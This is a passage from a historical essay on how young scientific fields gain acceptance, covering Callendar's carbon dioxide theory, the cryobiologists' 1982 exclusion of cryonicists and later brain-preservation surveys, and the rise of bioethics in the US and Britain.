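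Other scientists made nearly the same claim as Callendar, so their reception gives a rough test of how much credentials counted. Arrhenius answered Ångström in a long 1901 paper, where he correctly argued that absorption in the dry upper air was what mattered. He won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry two years later, yet other scientists seem not to have noticed or understood his reply. In 1931 E. O. Hulburt, a physicist at the US Naval Research Laboratory, calculated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the surface by about 4°C. Hardly anyone noticed that either, partly because Hulburt was little known and published in the *Physical Review*, which few meteorologists read. Callendar had less formal training than either man but got more attention from meteorologists, probably because he took his work to their society and wrote for their journal.

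The comparison is incomplete because Arrhenius and Hulburt were also outsiders to meteorology. If Simpson had changed his mind and argued for the theory, his colleagues might well have listened. Newspapers reported his views on long-term climate. *Return of Ice Age* (1938), published that November in New Zealand's Ashburton Guardian, called Simpson world-famed and reported that he now expected the next ice age a thousand years later than he had previously thought.

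### What changed in the 1950s

The physics changed first. During and after the Second World War, better instruments showed that the bands in which carbon dioxide and water vapour absorb heat separate into narrow lines at the low pressures of the upper air, and that the main lines of the two gases do not coincide. Earlier scientists had seen broad, overlapping bands. Callendar had argued in 1941 that the overlap was incomplete, but he had only scattered data. The new measurements came largely from American military research, because weapons engineers needed to know how infrared radiation travels through air.

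Gilbert Plass, a physicist who did calculations for those engineers, took up the climate question out of curiosity. He used a digital computer to calculate how radiation moved through the atmosphere, layer by layer. In *Carbon Dioxide Theory of Climatic Change*, Plass (1956) traced the standard objection about water vapour to early, approximate calculations. He estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the world by 3–4°C. Meteorologists distrusted the number, since Plass had also ignored changes in cloud, but he had shown that they could no longer use water vapour to rule out the theory.

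Scientists took longer to settle how much of the added carbon dioxide the oceans would absorb. In 1957 Roger Revelle, director of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California, and the chemist Hans Suess used radioactive carbon to show that a molecule of carbon dioxide typically passes from the air into the sea within about ten years. At first this seemed to confirm that the sea would absorb the surplus. But Revelle had also realised that the chemistry of seawater drives most of the added gas back out, so the surface layer can hold only about a tenth of what a simple calculation predicts. He taped a paragraph about this onto the draft of their paper, but few readers saw its importance. Callendar, who cited the paper in 1958, still could not understand why the oceans had absorbed so little. Although Revelle headed a major institute, his argument needed restating, and two meteorologists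 in Sweden, Bert Bolin and Erik Eriksson, explained it clearly in 1959. For some years other scientists credited them with it.

It was still unclear whether carbon dioxide was rising. A Scandinavian group set up 15 measuring stations in the mid-1950s, but their readings differed by as much as a factor of two, mostly because the group's methods were poor. Revelle and Suess had a better chance of finding out because the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research programme in 1957 and 1958, brought new money into the earth sciences. They hired a young geochemist, Charles Keeling, who insisted on an expensive infrared instrument that most scientists thought unnecessary. Keeling measured the air in Antarctica and on Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii. By 1960, after only two full years of Antarctic readings, he reported a rise.

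Evidence explains the theory's recovery better than reputation does. Plass, Revelle and Keeling each answered an objection that scientists had raised against Callendar, and the theory gained support as they did so. This happened even though temperatures in the northern hemisphere had been falling since the 1940s, which some climatologists took as a reason to doubt the theory. The field also didn't need eminent meteorologists to adopt the theory first. Plass was a physicist, Suess a chemist, Revelle an oceanographer and Keeling a geochemist.

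Unlike Callendar, these scientists held posts that came with equipment and money. Callendar could only sort through other people's old readings, whereas Revelle could pay someone to take new ones. Even so, a shortage of funds soon closed Keeling's Antarctic station. Standing therefore mattered a good deal for producing the evidence, even if it mattered less for persuading people afterward.

### Recruits, money and uptake

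There is no sign that Callendar raised money for climate research or drew anyone into it full-time. He had no students to direct towards the subject and no jobs to offer. His main partner on the infrared work was Gordon Sutherland, a Cambridge physicist. They began working together on a wartime project that included burning captured German fuel to find out where it came from, and they published a review of how atmospheric gases absorb infrared radiation.

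Other scientists did use Callendar's work. Revelle and Suess cited him and Plass, and called the rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide from industrial fuel burning the "Callendar effect". Weart argues that the question of carbon dioxide warming would have been invisible in 1950 without Callendar's devotion to it. But Weart's American Institute of Physics history also contains a reason to doubt this. Textbook writers felt obliged to mention the theory, if only to refute it, because men as distinguished as Arrhenius had once held it. Weart also points out that the scientists who worked on the subject in the 1950s before Keeling came from other work and soon went back to it. Callendar may have kept them from overlooking the question, but he did not build a field around it.

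By the time Callendar died, in October 1964, researchers accepted that carbon dioxide was rising and deserved study, though few were worried. A year later, a panel of the US President's Science Advisory Committee reported that the gas might noticeably change the climate by 2000. Revelle and Keeling helped write the report's chapter on carbon dioxide.

Scientists risked little by citing Callendar. He predicted no disaster, asked nobody to change careers, and had no embarrassing outside interest like the one in UFOs that politicians later used against James McDonald when he warned about the ozone layer.

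## Cryonics and the cryobiologists, 1962 to 2026

Robert Ettinger, a physics teacher in Michigan, published *The Prospect of Immortality* himself in 1962, and Doubleday reissued it in 1964. He proposed freezing people as soon as they died and storing them until medicine could cure whatever had killed them and repair the damage from freezing. Nobody knew how to do either, but Ettinger argued that a frozen body has some chance of living again, however small, and a buried one has none.

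The practice became known as cryonics. In *The case for cryonics*, Moen (2015) defines it as preserving at low temperature people whom today's medicine can no longer keep alive, in the hope that future medicine can revive them and restore their health. Moen, a philosopher writing in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, thinks cryonics has a small but real chance of working, but still places it "at the outer edge of science".

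Cryobiology is the study of how cold affects living things. Its successes include pregnancies from frozen sperm, first achieved in 1953, and from frozen eggs, first reported in 1986, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. Cryobiologists can thaw sperm and check whether they swim, but cryonics organisations, which freeze people who are legally dead, cannot thaw a person to find out whether the procedure worked.

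### The first patients

The cryonicist R. Michael Perry (1992) compiled a history of the early freezings for the magazine *Cryonics*. In April 1966 an Arizona firm, run by a wigmaker who hoped to profit from freezing, placed the first person in liquid nitrogen. She had been embalmed at a mortuary two months earlier, and within a year her relatives had her thawed and buried. In January 1967 Robert Nelson's Cryonics Society of California froze James Bedford soon after he died. His family took the body away and looked after it for about two decades. Of the seventeen people frozen by the end of 1973, Bedford is the only one still frozen.

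Most of the failures had to do with money. Relatives who had agreed to pay for storage later stopped, and liquid nitrogen boils away if nobody tops it up. Nelson put his patients in an underground vault at a cemetery in Chatsworth, a suburb of Los Angeles. He and a mortician spent most of a night packing four of them into one capsule, and he seems to have let them thaw by about the end of 1971. In all, nine people thawed at Chatsworth.

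Local reporters found out in 1979, and one wrote of a stench that "spins the stomach". Nelson told the press that there had been no money and that he had done nothing criminal. Relatives sued, and a court found that Nelson had committed fraud. It ordered him and the mortician to pay them nearly a million dollars, but Nelson never paid his share.

### Publicity and early goodwill

Publicity came long before research. Ettinger wrote for the general public. According to *Cryonics* (1983), then the newsletter of the Alcor Life Extension Foundation, a cryonics organisation in California, the science fiction writer Frederik Pohl promoted cryonics in *Playboy* in 1964 and in hundreds of television and radio appearances. The early groups could afford few experiments. In 1974 the cryobiologist Jerome Sherman sent Ettinger a plan for testing and improving the freezing methods, but the cryonicists turned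 it down for lack of money.

Most of what is known about how cryobiologists responded comes from cryonicists, above all from Mike Darwin's *Cold War* (1991). Darwin was a leading cryonicist, and he warns readers that he was one of the "generals" in the war he describes. He quotes letters and minutes that a historian could check, but several of his accusations rest on informants he does not name.

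By his account, relations began well. Cryobiologists who saw Ettinger's manuscript in about 1963 were divided, and several were interested. Five of them still sat on the scientific advisory council of the Cryonics Societies of America in March 1969. Armand Karow, who studied the freezing of rat hearts, accepted a grant from the New York cryonics society and wrote a column for its newsletter. When that society had to freeze its first patient without notice in July 1968, its secretary telephoned the cryobiologist Arthur Rowe, who gave advice on chemicals and temperatures. Rowe later became one of cryonics' harshest critics and was known for repeating that reviving a frozen person is like turning hamburger back into a cow.

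The goodwill was gone by about 1970. Colleagues pressed all the cryobiologists on the advisory council to resign, and Karow came to believe that he had lost a place on the editorial board of the journal *Cryobiology* because of his link with cryonics. Darwin also alleges that Harold Meryman, who became president of the Society for Cryobiology, threatened to organise a boycott of the only firm that made storage vessels for whole bodies. Darwin's source is an unnamed manager at the firm.

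In April 1980 another cryobiologist, Maxim Persidsky, urged California's funeral regulators to investigate and stop the cryonics organisations. He argued that soon after death, brain cells release enzymes that digest them from within, damaging the brain irreversibly before anyone can begin freezing it. Darwin answered with a list of laboratory studies, most of them from before 1980, in which cells and brain tissue kept their structure for an hour or more without blood flow.

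Darwin suggests that his own talk then turned dislike into formal action. At the Society's June 1981 meeting in St. Louis, Sherman invited him to show slides of a cryonics procedure to about 15 people. A false rumour spread that the slides had shown severed heads, and the Society's officers worried about what would have happened if a reporter had been present. The thawed bodies at Chatsworth probably mattered at least as much. Newspapers had reported on them two years earlier, and when Meryman attacked cryonics at a 1985 meeting, he used newspaper stories as his evidence.

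### The drafts and the vote of 1982

Meryman drafted a policy on "cadaver freezing" in September 1981. The 2010 blog post *Society for Cryobiology statements on cryonics* collects this and the later drafts, all from Alcor's website. The cryobiologists' side of the argument therefore survives mainly in copies kept by their opponents.

Meryman conceded that what people do with their dead is their own business, and that freezing and reviving a whole mammal was a legitimate aim that scientists might one day achieve. But he argued that freezing a person could not work with existing methods, because no one had yet confirmed the successful preservation of even one intact animal organ. He also thought that scientists would learn nothing from it, since the knowledge needed for revival would come from patient laboratory research. The organisations charged tens of thousands of dollars while implying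 that their customers might live again, which in his view "borders more on fraud than either faith or science". He recommended that the Society refuse membership to anyone engaged in cryonics.

In another draft, which is undated, Meryman put the chance of reviving a frozen human at zero. David Pegg, a British specialist in preserving organs, revised the text in March 1982. He treated choosing freezing over burial as a matter of personal belief, but held that when a cryonics group told people the corpse might live again, it was making a factual claim that scientists could properly judge. He judged the chance "infinitesimally low" and described selling the service as unfounded optimism at best and fraud at worst.

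Darwin replied to Meryman in a letter that Cryonics (1982) printed in full. He wrote that a cryobiologist who freezes a kidney does not know whether it will survive either, and nobody calls that an act of faith. He compared cryonics to trying to resuscitate someone who has collapsed, when the rescuer does not know the odds. He also claimed that his group had learned things from its patients, for example that the protective chemical glycerol does spread through a human brain.

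Darwin's comparison with the kidney is weaker than he suggested. A kidney experiment ends when the surgeon thaws the organ and sees whether it works, and other researchers can learn from a failure. A cryonics patient may wait centuries, so the question of whether patients can be revived stays open however many people an organisation freezes. Darwin had a better case on the word "faith", since a person can pay for a long shot without believing it will succeed. Critics still compare cryonics to religion, as Science-Based Medicine's *Cold reality versus the wishful thinking of cryonics* does.

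The Society's final policy was much milder than the drafts. It did not mention fraud or give odds, but it stated that cadaver freezing "is not science" and that storing a body in hope of revival is an act of faith. Cryonicists took credit for the milder wording, because Darwin had sent the Society what the newsletter called "ominous" letters, and the Society's lawyers had then advised it to say nothing about cryonics beyond the agreed text. But Meryman had already had second thoughts. In a note for a board meeting in March 1982, weeks before Darwin's reply, he worried that his drafts would cause controversy. He suggested drawing a clear line between science and "what is simply mortuary practice of no concern to us". His suggestion is a clear example of what Thomas Gieryn, who studied how scientists mark rivals as non-scientists, called boundary-work.

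The board brought new bylaws to the Society's annual meeting in Houston on 1 July 1982. Jerry Leaf, a cryonicist and Society member who did research at the University of California at Los Angeles, objected that too few directors were present. The board agreed to a postal ballot, and Leaf wrote to the members asking them to vote no. About 180 of the roughly 395 members voted (46%), with 93% backing the policy statement and 92% the bylaws. Only about a dozen opposed the statement. As Darwin acknowledges, the exclusion had wide support beyond a few officers.

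The new rule, section 2.04, took effect on 15 September 1982 and appears unchanged in the Society for Cryobiology's *Bylaws* (1995). By a two-thirds vote, the governors could refuse, suspend or expel anyone whose conduct they judged detrimental to the Society, including anyone who took part in or promoted freezing the dead "in the anticipation of their reanimation". The rule allowed the governors to exclude cryonicists but did not require it, so both sides overstated their case in a 1989 argument on American television, when Darwin said that a regulation kept cryonicists out and James Southard, the Society's vice-president, called this untrue.

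### Sound work from the wrong people

The clearest evidence that reputation affected the treatment of research comes from 1985. At the Society's meeting in Madison, Wisconsin, cryonicists presented two pieces of work on cooling dogs and replacing their blood, neither of which involved freezing the dead. The Society's president and treasurer both defended publishing the work, and the cryonicists agreed to leave out the names of their institutions and funders. But the board voted ten to none, with one abstention, to instruct the journal not to print the abstracts. According to the minutes Darwin quotes, the reason was that publication would be "detrimental to the Society for Cryobiology". Southard later said on television that reviewers had found the work was not proper science, but that reason does not appear in the minutes.

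Peter Mazur, one of the Society's directors, explained the reasoning in a letter to its lawyer less than a year later. He wrote that cryonicists should be kept out because they lacked scientific validity, attracted press attention and charged fees. He also feared for the careers of legitimate cryobiologists, and reported that younger members were complaining and might leave. He considered the hardest cases to be people whose work was "adequate scientifically" but who were publicly associated with body freezing. He was little concerned about people who held such views privately and otherwise behaved as ordinary cryobiologists.

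This was a judgement about association, and cryobiologists had good reason to avoid being mistaken for people in the cryonics business. Some cryonics customers had thawed in a cemetery, and members of the public often contacted the Society to ask about cryonics. Cryobiology was also a tiny field that depended on public money, and grants were hard to get. In 1991 Britain's Medical Research Council stopped funding Pegg's unit after nearly 15 years of work on organs.

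Some cryobiologists also objected on moral grounds. Meryman wrote in 1978 that the goal of freezing humans was "deeply disturbing" and that success would do society more harm than good. Darwin concludes that most cryobiologists did not want cryonics to work, but he bases this on private conversations and a few quotations.

The Society removed the rule in December 2017, after 35 years, giving up its power to punish people who hoped that the preserved dead could be revived. Its 2018 position statement keeps the structure of the 1982 statement but uses softer words. It describes preserving a body, head or brain after death as "an act of speculation or hope, not science", and therefore outside the Society's concern. Alcor's magazine, Cryonics (2018), announced that the Society was "no longer openly hostile". The Society's scientific judgement had barely changed, since it still held that nobody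 knows how to revive a preserved mammal.

### Muehlhauser's explanation

In his study of how young fields grow, Muehlhauser groups cryonics with molecular nanotechnology, the field Eric Drexler founded. Both grew very slowly, and he finds the same three problems in each. First, their advocates sought popular attention before doing much technical work. This annoyed scientists in neighbouring fields, who thought their own real research deserved the attention more, and some of whom wrongly assumed it had brought in a lot of money. Second, the advocates were dismissive of the neighbouring discipline, from which they most needed recruits and funds. Third, the scientists organised to keep them out, partly in response.

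The first part fits the record of cryonics well. According to Darwin, Pegg complained to a BBC presenter after a television appearance in 1989 that the press ignored serious work in favour of the "macabre lunacy" of the body freezers. But publicity cannot be the whole cause, because cryobiologists were still giving advice and taking grants several years after the book and the *Playboy* article. They most disliked the practice of freezing people, and some told the cryonicists that they would no longer object if the cryonicists stopped doing it and paid for research instead.

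The evidence that cryonicists provoked their exclusion by disparaging cryobiologists is weaker. Darwin maintains that cryonicists were polite until the mid-1980s and became aggressive only after the Society had acted against them. But in a letter of April 1982, he called one of Meryman's statements "laughable" and suggested that Meryman had been away from medicine too long. Meryman had already drafted the policy by then, however. If Darwin's chronology is roughly right, exclusion caused much of the disparagement. Muehlhauser has little basis for saying that the disparagement came first, since his account of the exclusion draws mainly on Darwin.

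Muehlhauser notes that his main source on the cryobiologists' conduct is a cryonicist who may be biased, and he is very unsure whether any of these factors made much difference. The doubtful feasibility of the central claims might explain the slow growth by itself, and it seems the most likely explanation for most of it. If someone had frozen and revived a mouse in 1975, the Society could hardly have kept its members away from the subject, however badly cryonicists behaved. The quarrel probably most affected work that was sound but unspectacular, like the research on dogs.

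### Vitrification and the route through the discipline

The way freezing injures tissue depends on how fast the tissue cools. When it cools slowly, ice forms first outside the cells, and water flows out of them and freezes too. The cells shrink and their contents become more concentrated. When tissue cools quickly, the water cannot escape in time and freezes inside the cells.

Alan Trounson, a leading expert on freezing embryos, said on Australian television in 1990 that ice would form inside a cryonics patient's cells however slowly they cooled. Darwin said this was false, and a 1984 review by Mazur, a critic of cryonics, supports him. Mazur wrote that embryos freeze internally when they cool faster than about 3°C a minute, and a cryonics patient cools at about 0.06°C a minute. On this point Darwin, the outsider, had read more widely than Trounson. This doesn't show that slow freezing preserves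 a brain, because shrinkage and the ice between cells also do damage.

Gregory Fahy worked on vitrification, a way to avoid ice altogether. A researcher replaces much of the water in the tissue with protective chemicals, so that it cools into a glass-like solid without forming crystals. At the strength required, however, the chemicals can poison the tissue. Fahy began publishing on vitrifying organs in 1981 and presented it as a way to store them for transplant, an aim other cryobiologists shared. He was also the treasurer who defended the cryonicists' research in 1985. His standing in the discipline won them no votes on the board that day, but it let him pursue a method they badly needed.

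In 2015, while the 1982 rule was still in force, Robert McIntyre and Fahy published another method, aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, in the Society's own journal, *Cryobiology*. It begins with a fixative, a chemical that locks proteins in place and stops decay, followed by protective chemicals and deep cold. A fixed brain cannot simply be warmed and restarted. A future scientist would have to repair it molecule by molecule or read its structure and rebuild the mind in another form, such as a computer simulation called a whole brain emulation.

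Scientists can already inspect how well a brain's structure has been preserved. The Brain Preservation Foundation, a non-profit, had offered a prize for preserving the fine structure of an entire brain, which judges could check with an electron microscope. McIntyre and Fahy won it in 2018 with a pig's brain, as Cryonics (2019) mentions. Like the accuracy thresholds in the longitude competition, the prize set a measurable goal in place of an argument about the distant future. It didn't test whether the preserved structure holds enough information or whether someone could one day use it, and the patient benefits only if both are true.

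In *Structural brain preservation*, McKenzie, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024) used this approach to restate cryonics in full. They define the goal as preserving the physical structures that encode memory and personality, by whatever method works best. This makes cold optional, and they discuss storing a fixed brain in preservative fluid at room temperature, as brain banks already do. Several of the paper's 13 authors come from organisations that offer or promote preservation, and one is George Church, a well-known geneticist at Harvard. Twelve days later, McKenzie, Wowk and colleagues (2024) published *Biostasis*, a research plan with a co-author from the Allen Institute, a major centre for brain science. They state that reversible preservation of humans is not yet possible.

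These papers have a better claim to academic attention than the earlier *Scientists' Open Letter on Cryonics*, because readers can check their arguments, while the letter relies on its signatories' standing. The signatories, some of them from MIT, Harvard and Cambridge, call cryonics a "legitimate science-based endeavor". But only people who agree with an open letter sign it, and many of these signatories worked in subjects like computing, ethics and theology.

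### What 312 neuroscientists and 334 physicians thought

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie have since surveyed two groups of experts on whether they find preservation plausible. *What are memories made of?* (2025) surveyed neuroscientists, and *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (2026) surveyed doctors. Both appeared in *PLOS One*.

| | Neuroscientists | US physicians |
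|---|---|---|
| Date of survey | August to October 2024 | October 2025 |
| Respondents | 312, of whom 230 finished | 334 |
| Where the authors found them | Researchers on the physical basis of memory, and people listed in the abstracts of a computational neuroscience conference | Sermo, an online platform for verified health professionals |
| Response | 12.1% of the memory researchers and 7.3% of the conference group | 598 people answered an open invitation, and quotas by specialty turned away 208 |
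| Payment | $75 or $20 | $28 or $43 |
| Median answer to the main question | 41% | 25.5% |

On the main question, the neuroscientists estimated the probability that a brain "successfully preserved" by the aldehyde method would "retain sufficient information to theoretically decode at least some long-term memories". The median was 41%, but few answers were near it because they clustered around 10% and 75%. The median was 40% on a separate question about whether someone could in theory build an emulation that reproduced the original brain's memories. The memory specialists gave lower estimates than the conference group on the main question, at 30% against 50%, but there were too few of them for the difference to be statistically significant.

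The doctors read about an elderly patient whom a team had preserved within minutes of cardiac arrest. Scans and biopsies showed that the patient's brain was intact down to the connections between cells. The doctors estimated the probability that much of the information behind memory and personality survived, so that reviving the patient "may be technologically possible", however far off. When asked more simply how plausible they found the idea that preservation could allow some form of revival, 27.9% called it plausible and 47.0% implausible.

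Both medians depend on assumptions that favour preservation. Respondents had to assume perfect technique, but real patients usually go without blood flow for some time before preservation can start. The doctors' question also contains the words "may be", so their answers do not estimate the chance that the patient will live again. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues nevertheless refer to a 25.5% estimate of "revival success" and compare it with the share of patients who reach hospital alive after resuscitation. The comparison is misleading because the 25.5% is a guess about information in an ideal case, not a count of survivors.

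Sampling could have pushed the results either way. The neuroscientists' invitation mentioned only memory, which was a good precaution against attracting enthusiasts, but more than nine in ten of those invited did not reply. The doctors' invitation had "preservation procedures" in its title, so doctors interested in the subject may have been more likely to click. Doctors who knew more about preservation gave somewhat higher estimates, perhaps because the science persuaded them or perhaps because they already liked the idea and so had read about it.

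All three authors have ties to cryonics, as Gizmodo's *Neurosurgeons Are Weirdly Optimistic About Cryonics for Life Extension, Survey Finds* points out. Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston, a neuroscientist at Monash University in Australia, advises the Brain Preservation Foundation and wrote a book arguing that humanity should abolish death. Andrew McKenzie works for a brain preservation organisation in Oregon. Emil Kendziorra is chief executive of a cryonics company and owns shares in it. (The article's headline relies on a median of 72% for neurosurgeons. The paper itself reports medians of roughly 20% to 30% across specialties.)

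In a post on the results, *According to doctors, how feasible is preserving the dying for future revival?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston writes that he wants preservation to work and had hoped for findings like these. He published the questions and the raw data, and invited sceptics to repeat the survey. Others have been less careful. Kendziorra's company, Tomorrow.bio, tells potential customers on its home page that physicians see "a relevant chance" of future revival. An online post, *Neuroscientist survey says P(brain preservation works) is substantial*, treats the earlier survey as a reason for readers to change their minds about signing up.

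Surveys like these can correct the false impression that doctors uniformly regard cryonics as absurd. Nearly half the doctors found revival implausible, but 58.1% agreed, and only 20.1% disagreed, that discussing preservation with a dying patient who wanted it, and helping the patient get it, could be consistent with compassionate care.

The two surveys are much weaker evidence that cryonics has become a legitimate field of research. An anonymous respondent can call an idea 40% likely without risk, and neither paper reports whether respondents would hire someone who worked on it, referee a paper about it or support a grant. Neither survey was designed to sample cryobiologists, who had excluded cryonics in the first place. Their 1982 judgement concerned corpses frozen with the methods of the day, so a neuroscientist could agree with all of it and still give a high probability for an ideally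 fixed brain.

### Who joined, who paid and who used the ideas

Ettinger's reputation seems to have mattered less than that of the practice he started. None of the Society's drafts mentions him or his lack of training in biology. Even cryobiologists with doctorates risked their careers if they openly supported cryonics. Darwin reports that in 1981 a supervisor threatened to dismiss an eminent organ researcher over his cryonics membership, and warned that he would never get another federal grant if it became public. The researcher was already hiding his cryonics bracelet by wearing it on his ankle. Darwin does not name him, so the story is hard to verify, but Mazur's letter shows that the Society wanted this kind of discretion.

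The effect on recruitment was therefore probably real, though its size is unknown. Darwin claims that bright young people who would have become cryobiologists chose other careers, and also that closet cryonicists made most of the practical progress in preserving organs. If both claims are true, cryonics drew some talented people into cryobiology while its reputation kept others out. More recent recruits have come from outside the discipline. One co-author of the structural brain preservation paper first learned of cryonics from blog posts, some of them by Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose early followers in AI safety overlapped with cryonicists. Cryonics organisations report that several hundred people have been preserved worldwide and thousands more have signed up.

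Members and private donors funded the movement, but for a long time they gave very little. In about 1982 Darwin could not persuade any of the movement's millionaires to give $7,500 for a storage vessel, and people of ordinary means paid instead. Ettinger and other early cryonicists believed that cryobiologists would at least have kept quiet if the movement had been rich enough to pay for their research. Some cryobiologists had accepted its grants in the 1960s, so the idea is not absurd. But a larger movement would also have frozen more people, and the cryobiologists objected to that practice.

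Uptake under the new name has begun on a small scale. The 2026 case report *Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying* uses the term "structural brain preservation", which it abbreviates and pairs with "cryonics". It also cites the physician survey, in which 70.7% of the doctors said they would allow a dying patient who wanted preservation to be given drugs to prevent blood clots.

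Public money has gone to preserving organs. In October 2026 ATP-BIO, a research centre supported by the US National Science Foundation, announced in *Landmark Study Demonstrates First Successful Long-Term Cryopreservation and Nanowarming of Human-Scale Kidneys* (2026) that scientists had stored human-sized kidneys at low temperature for a long period and successfully rewarmed them. When Meryman wrote his first draft in 1981, he could say that nobody had done this with any animal organ.

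## Bioethics and the medical profession, 1960s to 1980s

American doctors were losing control of medical ethics while cryobiologists were voting to keep cryonicists out of their society. Until the 1960s, few people questioned that doctors should settle the ethics of medicine among themselves. By the mid-1980s, theologians, philosophers and lawyers who had never treated a patient were helping to write the rules for research on people, advising hospitals and teaching medical students. They called their subject bioethics, the study of the ethical questions that medicine and biology raise.

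Many of the questions came from new machines. Dialysis could keep people with failed kidneys alive, but hospitals had too few machines and had to choose which patients to treat. Ventilators could keep a body breathing after the brain had stopped working, so doctors had to decide when such a patient was dead. Scandals raised other questions. In 1972 Americans learned that government doctors had left hundreds of Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, untreated for syphilis for decades to study the disease. Medical training gave doctors no special skill in answering such questions. *The Emergence and Development of Bioethics in the UK* (Chadwick and Wilson, 2018) recounts the philosopher Daniel Callahan's view that the public had stopped assuming a well-trained doctor would also make sound moral choices.

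### Two centres and their donors

Callahan suggested a research centre on medical advances to a neighbour, the psychiatrist Willard Gaylin, at a Christmas party in 1968. Gaylin agreed the next day, according to the centre, which was later named the Hastings Center. It opened in 1969 in a suburb of New York, and its first major project was on how to define death by the state of the brain. Its money came from the Rockefeller Foundation, the federal National Endowment for the Humanities, and individual donors including John D. Rockefeller III.

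The Kennedy Institute of Ethics opened in July 1971 at Georgetown University in Washington, with $1.35 million from the Kennedy family's foundation. According to *Bioethics Centers*, Hastings avoided ties to a university for fear of losing its mix of disciplines, whereas the Kennedy Institute set up professorships and a degree programme with Georgetown's philosophy department. Within three years the institute had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students.

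Muehlhauser estimates that funders spent $10 million to $20 million on bioethics from the late 1960s through the 1970s, though this is his own rough figure and not a total from the published histories. He quotes the historians of bioethics Renée Fox and Judith Swazey, who thought it highly likely that the field "would have been stillborn" without foundations and federal agencies. Muehlhauser himself thinks the field would have grown much more slowly without its early donors, but he isn't sure, and he adds that they "got lucky" in how much their grants achieved. Public money arrived so early that nobody can separate its effect from that of private gifts.

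### Commissions that wanted outsiders

Senator Edward Kennedy wanted ethicists, theologians and lawyers, as well as doctors, to shape federal policy. In 1974 Congress set up a national commission to protect people who take part in research, and the law limited scientists and doctors to five of its 11 seats. A career outside medicine was a qualification for the other seats, an advantage that neither Guy Callendar nor the cryonicists had ever had.

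Tom Beauchamp, a philosopher at the Kennedy Institute, one of the new centres, was the main writer of the commission's Belmont Report (1978). The report based the ethics of research on three principles: respect for persons, beneficence (doing good and avoiding harm) and justice. A year later Beauchamp and James Childress, another early member of the institute, published *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. It gave doctors four principles to weigh in any case: respect for the patient's autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice.

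Hospitals followed by setting up ethics committees. Robert Baker's history *Before Bioethics* (2013), which Muehlhauser quotes, cites a 1983 survey of more than 400 hospitals with over 200 beds, in which only 4.3% had an ethics committee. A presidential commission then published a model law for setting up such committees, and by 1985, 60% of hospitals had one. The American Medical Association (AMA), the main doctors' organisation, had opposed the idea.

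### What medical students had to learn

Baker writes that in 1972 none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, and 15 offered no teaching on it. By 1984, he writes, 84% required such a course in the first two years.

Other accounts support the first figure but not the second. *Bioethics Education*, an encyclopedia article, attributes the 84% to a 1985 study of schools with "some form of human values curricula". *Time for a unified approach to medical ethics* (Lakhan, Hamlat and colleagues, 2009) also describes it as the share that taught "human values", a broader subject than ethics. Neither account says the courses were compulsory, and counts of required teaching are much lower. The 1982 figure comes from an AMA survey reported in *Teaching Ethics in the Health Care Setting Part I*.

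| Year | US medical schools requiring ethics | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 0 of 94 that responded | Baker, quoted by Muehlhauser |
| 1974 | 6 of 107 that responded | *Bioethics Education* |
| 1982 | 38 of 127 | *Teaching Ethics in the Health Care Setting Part I* |
| 1989 | 43 of 127 as a separate course; 100 within other required courses | *Teaching Ethics in the Health Care Setting Part I* |
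| 2000 | 46 of 125 as a separate course; 104 within other required courses | *Bioethics Education* |

Baker's claim about 1984 is therefore probably wrong if it refers to separate courses, which only about a third of schools required five years later. It is closer to the truth if it includes ethics taught as part of other courses. Compulsory teaching spread quickly and has continued to spread. In a later survey, *Ethics education in US allopathic medical schools*, 54 of 61 responding schools had a mandatory introductory course, though the response rate was only 39%.

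Of the 107 schools in the 1974 survey, 97 already taught medical ethics in some form. But according to Baker, publishers had no market for a textbook because almost none of the schools required a course. When schools began to need a textbook, Beauchamp and Childress's book was available, and students learned to discuss cases using its four principles instead of the AMA's code.

Doctors' organisations helped to bring ethics teaching into medical schools. In 1985 the committee that accredits American medical schools began requiring them to teach ethical subjects relevant to medicine. The American Medical Association was one of the committee's two sponsors.

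### Did doctors leave a gap?

Baker argues that American doctors lost control of medical ethics because their profession had given up its authority. New machines cannot fully explain the loss, because European hospitals had them too. In 1903 the AMA revised its code of ethics and left each doctor to interpret the standards, an approach it kept until the 1970s. It also spent much of its energy opposing government health insurance and the racial integration of medicine. When judges and legislators needed guidance on research or dying patients, the AMA had little to offer, so they turned to people who could provide it.

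To test this, Baker compares the United States with two countries where he thinks doctors kept their authority. The Royal Dutch Medical Association negotiated the rules for euthanasia with the legal authorities, and bioethicists had no major part in the decisions. Britain's National Health Service quietly denied dialysis to older patients without protest from bioethicists. In the passage Muehlhauser quotes, euthanasia is the only Dutch example, and one example is weak evidence for a claim about a whole country.

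The British evidence is fuller, and it supports Baker only up to about 1980. Chadwick and Wilson, a bioethicist and a historian, agree that British doctors kept control through the 1970s, when the *British Medical Journal* called bioethics "an American trend". Judges helped by measuring doctors' conduct against normal medical practice, and ministers helped by saying that ethical questions were for the profession to settle. Doctors also faced few rivals, because most British philosophers, influenced by A. J. Ayer's claim that moral statements only express emotion, thought that practical advice was not their job.

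British outsiders then gained influence even though doctors had left no gap for them to fill. The reception of two similar proposals shows the change. In 1967 the doctor Maurice Pappworth published *Human Guinea Pigs*, which described dangerous experiments on patients who did not know they were taking part. He asked for a law requiring a committee with at least one non-doctor, preferably a lawyer, to review every research project. The government refused. In 1980 the academic lawyer Ian Kennedy used the Reith Lectures, a prestigious BBC radio series, to argue that outsiders should set standards for doctors. Some listeners called this "doctor bashing", but the president of the Royal College of Physicians said Kennedy's views had to be taken seriously.

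Kennedy did better than Pappworth, although only Pappworth had medical credentials. Chadwick and Wilson attribute the difference to the 1979 election of Margaret Thatcher, whose government distrusted self-regulating professions. The head of Leicester's medical school advised colleagues to study Kennedy because his views had "the enormous advantage of following the current political tide". The comparison is imperfect, since Kennedy also had a national broadcast and an American model to point to. But in 1982 the government chose another outsider, the philosopher Mary Warnock, to lead its inquiry into test-tube babies and embryo research. Members of other professions outnumbered the doctors and scientists on her committee.

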